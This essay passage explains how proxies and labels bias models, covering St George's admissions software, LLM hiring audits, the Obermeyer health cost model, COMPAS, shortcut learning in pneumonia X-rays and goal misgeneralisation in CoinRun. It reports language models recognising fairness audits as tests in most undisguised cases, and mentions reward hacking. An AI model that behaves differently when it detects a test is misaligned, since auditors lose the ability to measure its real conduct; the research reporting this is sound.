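Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986, when he found an administrator using the program. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking the administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score changed from 19, which meant an interview, to 37, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties. However, IEEE Spectrum describes the penalties as points taken off, while in Collier's account a higher score was worse.

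Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke took the matter to the Commission, which published its report in February 1988. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, *St. George's Medical School*). As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system".

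They also point out that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. Human selectors at other schools may have been at least as prejudiced, but nobody could test them as Collier tested the program, by changing one detail about an applicant and running the selection again.

### Why deleting sex from the data is not enough

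Removing the protected attribute, the characteristic on which selectors must not discriminate, does not always prevent discrimination. St George's discriminated by race even though its form never asked about it. The same thing can happen in a trained model, as the example of a hypothetical company shows.

Equal numbers of equally able men and women apply to the company, and its selectors accept 30% of the men and 20% of the women. If the training data include sex, the best-fitting model predicts a 0.30 probability of acceptance for men and 0.20 for women, matching the selectors' rates as the essay predictions matched the examiners' pass rates for tidy and untidy work. The company then deletes sex from the data, but the CVs still contain a phrase the selectors ignored, perhaps the name of a sport, that 80% of the women and 10% of the men use.

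Among 100 men and 100 women, 90 CVs contain the phrase, 80 from women and 10 from men. The other 110 come from 20 women and 90 men. The acceptance rates with and without the phrase are therefore

$$\frac{80 \times 0.20 + 10 \times 0.30}{90} \approx 0.21 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{20 \times 0.20 + 90 \times 0.30}{110} \approx 0.28.$$

In the model's new predictions, the phrase lowers an applicant's score because it indicates that the applicant is probably a woman, even though it has no connection with ability and did not influence the selectors. A feature that stands in for a protected attribute is also called a proxy.

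With sex deleted, women now average about 0.23 and men 0.27, so the gap has shrunk from ten points to five. But if the company used these scores to choose people, women would get fewer than half the places that the prejudiced selectors gave them. Those selectors filled 50 places with 30 men and 20 women. To fill 50 places from the top of the model's ranking, the company has to choose among the 110 people without the phrase, who are tied on 0.28. Drawing lots among them would give places to about 41 men and 9 women on average.

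Deleting the phrase as well would solve the problem in this example, but a real CV contains many weaker clues. The phrase is eight times as common among women as among men. If five words are each one and a half times as common among women and occur independently, the combination of all five is 7.6 times as common among women, and so almost as informative as the phrase. An engineer reading a list of 50,000 terms would have little reason to suspect any of these five. This is why Amazon could not be sure that its models were neutral after it edited out "women's".

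A better repair for the invented company is to keep sex in the training data. Within each sex, people with the phrase did no worse than people without it, so the phrase gets no weight in the model and sex accounts for the whole difference. The company can then score every applicant as if they were a man, which gives everyone 0.30. This repair would fail if the selectors had also disliked the phrase itself, since that prejudice would stay in the scores. It also requires the company to know which past applicants were women.

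The Commission for Racial Equality recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form, because without it nobody could compare the minority share of applicants with the minority share of students. Lowry and Macpherson found it ironic that protecting minority groups meant identifying them.

### Audits of language models

In the invented company, the men and women are equally able by assumption. In real files, a gap between 30% and 20% might come from prejudice or from a difference between the applicants, and the decisions alone aren't enough to tell which. Field experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's avoid this problem by changing only the applicant's name. Researchers now run the same test on general-purpose language models, which an employer can use to judge CVs without training them on its own past decisions.

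In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, they made four pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. They gave the model one candidate at a time, and it answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview. A second set of pairs compared men with women. The table gives the gap in the rate of "yes" answers for five of the models, in percentage points.

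| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white candidates by more than the 1.6 points that a large field experiment found among American employers. It gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, favouring the white candidate in 953 and the Black candidate in 443. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white candidates. Nine significantly favoured Black candidates, though two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The largest gap was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the later models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.80 points.

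Gao and colleagues suggest that the training after pretraining first reproduced, then overcorrected and finally neutralised the bias in the text. That is possible, but the evidence for the first stage comes from a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. That model had also been through preference training, so whether a model had preference training can't by itself explain the reversal. The study did not compare the same model before and after a given round of training.

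The newest audit found almost no effect of names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency triage to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants at once. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but placed some of them lower when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in other settings.

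It did not appear. They had planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two would look significant by chance alone, so they corrected for this, and none was significant afterward. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', but this difference was not significant after the correction. The rates of "yes" decisions differed by 0.2 percentage points, within the margin of error.

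The rankings were harder to test because the models recognised the tests. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models declared a tie every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. When the models were asked afterwards what a hobby or neighbourhood request had been for, their answers described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. A tie between nearly identical applications therefore doesn't show how a model would treat the more varied ones that arrive in practice.

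Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by mixing applications of different quality and balancing the names across them. The models' output then identified it, unprompted, as a fairness test only 2% of the time, and still showed no detectable racial preference. The applicant listed first gained about 0.11 of a place, an advantage at least comparable to any effect of race.

One of the researchers' checks shows how easily an audit can go wrong. In a subset with reworded instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but the two groups' scores came from different applications. The difference fell to 0.01 when the researchers used comparable applications for both groups.

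These results are reassuring for the five models as tested, but the test conditions were narrow. Each domain had only twelve basic profiles, names were the only sign of race, and the researchers switched off the models' reasoning where they could. The ranking tests for loans and patients were also too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the earlier study's. The audit did not test for the bias against dialect that Hofmann found.

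### Mobley v. Workday

Neither audit examined a commercial screening product, but a lawsuit may tell the public more about one. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers using its system rejected him more than 100 times. On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin largely refused Workday's request to dismiss the amended case, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). The remaining claims include one about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which may disadvantage people with disabilities. According to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, the judge had dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a group whether or not anyone intended it.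 The court has not decided whether the software discriminates.

Workday denies the claims, saying that its technology considers only qualifications and that its customers keep full control of hiring. Considering only qualifications wouldn't rule out bias, since the invented company's model didn't use sex as an input either. A recruiter with the final say may also correct less of the bias than the company expects. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wilson and others in which people chose candidates with advice from a biased system. When the bias was moderate, people's choices followed the system's racial preferences almost exactly, and they resisted only when it was extreme.

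### Preferences that past decisions do not explain

The program at St George's reproduced its selectors' biases. The audits fit that pattern less well, because several models favoured Black candidates, while field experiments on employers found the opposite preference. Other preferences the models showed have no clear counterpart in human prejudice.

Selection tools can also prefer machine-written text. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) had models compare 2,245 CVs that people had written before generative AI was common with machine-written versions. It reports that models favoured CVs they had generated over equivalent ones by people or other models. An applicant could then gain an advantage by using the same model as the employer. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite a study by Laurito and others (2025) that found a broader preference for machine-written over human text, and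 they consider this preference unlikely to come from the training data.

That conclusion may be too strong. Pretraining text from before chatbots could hardly have taught a model to prefer chatbot prose, but preference training rewards a certain style, and a model might reward the same style when it acts as a judge. The machine-written versions might also be clearer. The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing texts of equal quality, so their conclusions depend on how well they measured quality. Even if preference training is the cause, the model would be judging applicants by a writing style that nobody meant it to use as a test.

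Biases about invented groups are harder to attribute to training text. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe experiments by Wu and others (2025) in which language models chose among candidates from invented groups. The models came to favour some groups over others, even though the groups were equally good and the models could not have read about them. The study's title attributes this to "adaptive exploration", meaning how the models learned from their own choices.

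In a simple case, an employer hires one person from each of two new groups. Half of all recruits from each group do well, but by chance the first recruit does well and the second does badly. From then on, the employer always hires from the group with the higher success rate so far. The first group's rate can never fall to zero, because it has one success on record, and the second group's rate stays at zero because the employer never hires from it again. The first two recruits will have different results half the time, so half of all such employers will shut out one group for good after a single hire from it. Removing prejudice from the old files would not prevent this, because the bias comes from the employer's hiring rule. The employer would have to keep hiring from both groups long enough to find out that they were equally good.

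## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

The admissions decisions at St George's were poor labels because the people who made them were biased. A label can also be accurate but the wrong thing to predict. In the best-documented case, American hospitals used a model to find the patients who most needed help, but the model was trained to predict spending on each patient's care. At a given score, the Black patients were considerably sicker than the White ones.

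*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined the model at a large academic hospital. The hospital ran a "care management" program that gave people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospital used a risk score to allocate them. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the program. For those above the 55th percentile, the patient's own doctor received the score with some background information and considered whether to enrol them. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

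The model's inputs were a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is an efficient summary of a person's health needs, available in many datasets and usable without cleaning. Sicker people cost more on average, and the programs exist partly to save money. The label was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

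### Equal scores and unequal health

The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, all of them insured. Their main test was calibration across groups. A score passes this test for some outcome if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{White}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid R, \text{Black}]$$

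Here $R$ is the score and $Y$ is the outcome. The result depends on which outcome the tester chooses. With next year's cost as $Y$, the model did well, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients had costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

It failed when $Y$ was health. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

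Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment by simulating a score without the gap. They replaced the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients the hospital would enrol automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A score that tracked illness would have put many more Black patients above the threshold, because they had 1.9 chronic conditions on average, against 1.2 for White patients. A check that ignored health might have suggested that the model favoured Black patients, since they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of the people above the threshold, and their average score was slightly higher than that of White patients.

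### How an accurate prediction of cost misranks need

Suppose hospitals spend $1,000 a year per chronic condition on White patients and about $792 on Black patients. A predicted cost of $3,800 then corresponds to 3.8 conditions for a White patient and 4.8 for a Black patient, the same gap observed at the 97th percentile.

Suppose the program admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $3,800. A White patient with four conditions, who will cost $4,000, gets a place, but a Black patient with the same number of conditions, who will cost $3,168, doesn't. The model predicted both costs correctly, so a more accurate model or more data on costs wouldn't change the result.

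Real spending is much higher than in this example and doesn't rise by a fixed amount per condition, but the gap is in the same direction. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

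Lack of insurance can't explain this, since everyone in the sample was insured. The paper suggests that poorer patients have more trouble getting to a clinic or taking time off work, that some doctors treat Black patients differently, and that many Black patients trust the health system less. It cites a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. The hospital's records couldn't show how much each cause contributed.

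*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier summary of the research, stresses that the fault was in the choice of label, not in its measurement. The cost figures were accurate, and an insurer that wanted to forecast its spending could have used the model unchanged. Cost was a biased measure of need from the first patient the model scored, whereas some proxies fail only when a powerful optimiser exploits the gap between the proxy and the goal.

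### Training on other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores in the remaining third of the data.

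| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict, but none did badly on the others. Training on health instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group selected, yet a developer who compared only the models' accuracy might have thought the choice of label unimportant. The group selected by health accounted for a smaller part of total spending, so a hospital that only wanted to find its most expensive patients would still prefer the model trained on cost.

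The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Choosing the patients in the same score bands who had the most predicted conditions would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so the doctors weren't responsible for the whole outcome.

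The researchers sent their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes a plan to include the improvements in a later version of the product.

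The paper doesn't name the company or the product, but New York's regulators identified them as UnitedHealth and its Impact Pro software in a letter quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

### What the study could not show

The program was meant for the patients who would benefit most from it. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs, and the study did too. But some very sick people may gain little from extra nursing, while others with fewer conditions could avoid a hospital stay. The study didn't measure how enrolment affected patients, so it can't show how many the bias harmed. The 46.5% is the share under a rule that gives places to the sickest.

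The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy for health. A condition is recorded only if someone diagnoses it, and people who see doctors less often have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients in this study saw doctors less often, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one, and a model trained on recorded conditions would still underestimate some of their need. The blood tests are better evidence, but they also require a clinic visit.

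The study also covered a single hospital and compared only two racial groups. The manufacturer's replication makes it unlikely that the result was peculiar to that hospital. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, looked for other errors in a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer's team had released, with 48,784 patient-years generated from the real records. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction, 1.35, nearly matched the average outcome, 1.36, but the predictions were 0.78 conditions too low in the sickest third of the data and too high in the healthier groups.

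That sickest third included 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White patient-years. This difference explains part of the racial gap, since the score underestimated illness in that third for both races. But within the third, it underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'. A model trained to predict health had no detectable racial gap within any of the groups tested, and only a small one overall.

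The re-audit also found a gap between women and men, which the original study had not examined. A model trained on cost overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's. This would happen if women's care cost more per chronic condition, and an audit of race alone would miss it. The records were artificial, so these findings may not hold for the original patients.

### Why a score can pass one fairness test and fail another

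Calibration is one way to define fairness. Another is to require equal error rates, so that, for example, a healthy person is equally likely to get a high score by mistake in either group. When the outcome is more common in one group than the other, a score generally can't meet both requirements.

This conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same proportion of Black and white defendants rated high risk did reoffend.

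Both claims were correct, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that they had to be true together. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, as measured by new arrests. A hypothetical score is applied to 1,000 people from each group. In both groups, it flags 60% of those who will be rearrested, and 60% of the people it flags are rearrested.

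| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 510 | 390 |
| Flagged and rearrested | 306 | 234 |
| Flagged but not rearrested | 204 | 156 |
| All who were not rearrested | 490 | 610 |
| False positive rate | 204/490 = 42% | 156/610 = 26% |

The group with more rearrests has more correct flags. If the flags are equally reliable, it must also have more incorrect ones, and these fall on a smaller number of people who were not rearrested. In general,

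$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR}),$$

where $p$ is the share of the group with the outcome (its base rate) and PPV is the share of flagged people who have it. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of $p$, their false positive rates have to differ.

A court could equalise the false positive rates by accepting a difference between the groups in another measure. Chouldechova calculated that, if the flags stayed equally reliable for both groups, COMPAS would have to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were rearrested. She thought it might be better to let the reliability of the flags differ, for instance by using a separate cutoff for each group. That would mean treating two people with the same score differently because of their race.

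Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They asked for calibrated probabilities, and also for the same average score in both groups among people who have the outcome, and likewise among people who don't. Call these two averages $x$ and $y$. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so $px + (1-p)y = p$, which rearranges to

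$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x).$$

With base rates of 51% and 39%, the fraction is 1.04 for one group and 0.64 for the other. The same $x$ and $y$ can satisfy both equations only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which means the score predicts every case perfectly. If the score is imperfect, the same $x$ and $y$ can satisfy both equations only when the base rates are equal. The result also applies to scores that people assign by judgement.

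Rates of illness also differ between groups, so no hospital score could pass every fairness test. But that doesn't excuse the cost model, because it wasn't calibrated for health.

### Arrest as a proxy for offending

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which test to apply, but both measured reoffending by new arrests. Many offences never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that put police clearance rates at 46% for violent crimes and 19.4% for property crimes.

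Suppose that half the people in each of two groups reoffend, and that police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 40% and 30%, so a score calibrated for arrests has to be higher on average for the first group, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. The difference in base rates, and the conflict it creates between the fairness tests, would come entirely from using arrests as the label.

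Researchers don't know how much of the gap between 51% and 39% arose in this way. The problem is clearest for drug and traffic offences, where police find more crime if they look for it. Some analysts therefore use only arrests for violent crimes, because they consider them less biased. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that even for these crimes, the likelihood of arrest varied with the offender's race. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that arrests for violent crimes are also rarer, so designers have to choose between a more meaningful label and a more plentiful one. It attributes the bias in COMPAS to the human decision to use rearrest instead of reoffending.

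When a label is mismeasured, giving the model more information can make it worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) uses the example of a defendant's neighbourhood. Suppose two people each have three past arrests, but one lives where there are many more police. That person is more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will raise their score if it includes neighbourhood. But their three arrests probably represent fewer crimes, because police there catch more offenders. Including neighbourhood therefore makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. The paper's rule is to leave out any feature that, given the others, is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

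### Health-care risk scores since 2019

Researchers and vendors now have a standard way to test for this problem. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) tells organisations to define what an ideal algorithm would predict, then compare it with the one they have. According to 2023 slides on SCAN Health Plan's website, the playbook's makers found bias almost everywhere they looked and could fix nearly all of it by retraining on a better target. The slides also report that organisations commonly didn't know which algorithms they were using. Milliman (2020), which sells risk scores, applied the *Science* study's definition to two of its own models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of racial bias.

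Many hospitals that use predictive models do not check them for bias. In a 2023 survey of more than 2,400 American hospitals, 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those used them to find high-risk outpatients, much as the 2019 cost model did. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of the hospitals with models had checked their accuracy on local data and 44% had checked for bias. Local checks were less common for models that guided outpatient follow-up than for those that predicted inpatient risk. Even a hospital that checks for bias may miss it, since comparing predicted with actual costs by race would have revealed nothing wrong with the cost model. By 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive models, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, and most used models supplied by their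 electronic records vendor.

Two federal rules now affect such tools. The first is a 2024 regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* explains that the regulation requires organisations to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use decision tools in patient care. A federal court later struck down the regulation's provisions on gender identity. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that the core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026), and the Federal Register (2026) does not list the section on decision tools among the vacated anti-discrimination provisions.

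The second rule requires disclosure, and the government has proposed to weaken it. Since 2025, companies that sell certified electronic records have had to supply a "model card" for each predictive tool, with 31 items on how they built, tested and maintained it. In a letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compares the card to a nutrition label. The proposed replacement, known as HTI-5, would remove the model card requirement, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a page from ONC, the office that runs the certification program. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) still described HTI-5 as a proposal in August. If it takes effect, a hospital that wants to know what its risk score was trained to predict may have to rely on the vendor's willingness to answer.

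## An X-ray classifier that recognised the hospital

The risk score that American hospitals used was trained on the wrong label. A network trained to find pneumonia on chest X-rays used the finding in the radiologist's report as its label. This was much closer to what its makers wanted, but the network still learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained such networks on images from two American hospital systems and tested them on images from a third.

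The study used 112,120 X-rays from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable scanners, which staff take to inpatients too ill to go to the radiology department, whereas all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. The labelling also contributed to the gap, because the program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when a report mentioned it only as a possibility.

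### Accuracy inside and outside the training hospitals

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
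|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their pooled images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on each hospital's images separately. This is possible because most comparisons in the pool are between hospitals. About 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and 79.9% of the others came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. It wins whenever the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and it ties when both are from the same hospital, which counts as half a win:

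$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86$$

When Zech and colleagues tried this ranking on their test images, it scored 0.861. So a developer who saw only the network's score of 0.931 would have had a poor idea of how well it could recognise pneumonia in a lung. In Indiana the network scored 0.815, still the best of the three networks there. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

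The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital from the image alone, and it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token wouldn't have been enough to hide the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each sufficient to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

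A network could also separate Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a network built for one hospital could have used the scanner to help predict pneumonia.

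These findings do not prove that the pneumonia networks used such clues, so Zech and colleagues tested this with sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept pneumonia at 5% of each set and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 at the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Reversing the rates gave 0.849 and 0.683. The networks therefore did exploit the hospital when it predicted the label, and the gain disappeared elsewhere. It is less certain that the unbalanced networks did worse in Indiana than the balanced one, again because Indiana had only 39 cases.

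### Two rules that fit the same cases

The loss is the same whether a model uses a medical sign or another feature that predicts the label equally well. In the invented cases below, one rule diagnoses pneumonia from a shadow on the lung and the other from the metal token.

| X-ray | Shadow | Token | Correct label | Shadow rule | Token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | yes | yes | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
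| Training 2 | yes | yes | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| Training 3 | no | no | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| Training 4 | no | no | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| New 1 | yes | no | pneumonia | pneumonia | healthy |
| New 2 | no | yes | healthy | healthy | pneumonia |

Both rules have a loss of zero on the training cases, and so does any mixture of them. Let $s$ and $t$ be 1 when the shadow and the token are present and 0 when they are absent. The prediction

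$$f = w\,s + (1-w)\,t$$

is right on all four training cases for every value of $w$, since $s$ and $t$ are always equal there. A radiologist would choose $w = 1$ because she knows that pneumonia causes shadows and doesn't cause metal tokens. The training data don't contain that knowledge.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. Such models may behave very differently on data from elsewhere. Testing on more X-rays from the same hospitals would not show which of the two rules in the table the classifier had learned.

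D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the shortcut improves predictions on the training data, so the most accurate model has to use it. The pneumonia networks are such a case. If a faint shadow is three times as common on X-rays with pneumonia as on those without, then by Bayes' theorem the chance of pneumonia given that shadow is about 61% at Mount Sinai and under 4% at NIH. A network that gave patients with the shadow the same probability at both hospitals would have a higher loss than one that recognised the hospital.

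A shortcut may work at every hospital and still be useless. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that learns to find drains can score well wherever doctors use them, but it will miss the patients who haven't been treated yet. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that alters real chest X-rays to expose shortcuts, and tests with it indicate that recent diagnostic models may use one finding as a stand-in for another that often accompanies it. Shortcuts can also cause social bias. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) warns that a network may rely on a patient's demographic attributes when they are correlated with a disease.

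### A coin that moved

The same ambiguity can affect agents, which choose actions instead of labels. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced the game to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earns 10 points and ends the level, and nothing else earns points.

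Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels. But a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the agent could have collected most of these coins in passing.

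This behaviour could come from the rule "go right" or the rule "go to the wall at the end", since both fit the training levels. To separate the two, the researchers made the end wall passable, and in all 114 cases the agent passed through it and kept going right. A second part of the system, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come and is used to train the part that chooses actions. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no noticeable difference to them. So the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

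### A correct reward and a wrong goal

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since agents received it for reaching the coin wherever the coin was. The agents still competently pursued the wrong goal, which makes this a case of goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the term beyond reinforcement learning. They also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which rules out an agent that misses the coin because it can't jump high enough.

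In reward hacking, as in the racing game in the next section, the unwanted behaviour scores highly on the reward as written, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it scores badly. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level gets zero. If the designers had rewarded reaching the right-hand end, the agent might have behaved the same way, but the fault would have been in the reward, and they could have fixed it by rewriting that. When the reward is already correct, they have to change what the agent experiences or how it learns.

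Langosco and colleagues note that capability and goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning. Researchers therefore usually describe the X-ray networks as using a shortcut, without attributing a goal to them.

### Why training settles on one rule

The usual explanation is that when several rules fit, training finds the one easiest to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect a substitute goal to win if it depends on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback than the real one. "Right" is the same direction in every level, whereas the coin is a small object the agent has to find in the picture. In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests with keys. They trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half of them were useless.

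This account is easier to apply after an experiment than before it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) reports the opposite tendency, favouring shape over colour, in 108 agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes. Which feature is easier to learn evidently depends on the details of the pictures and the network.

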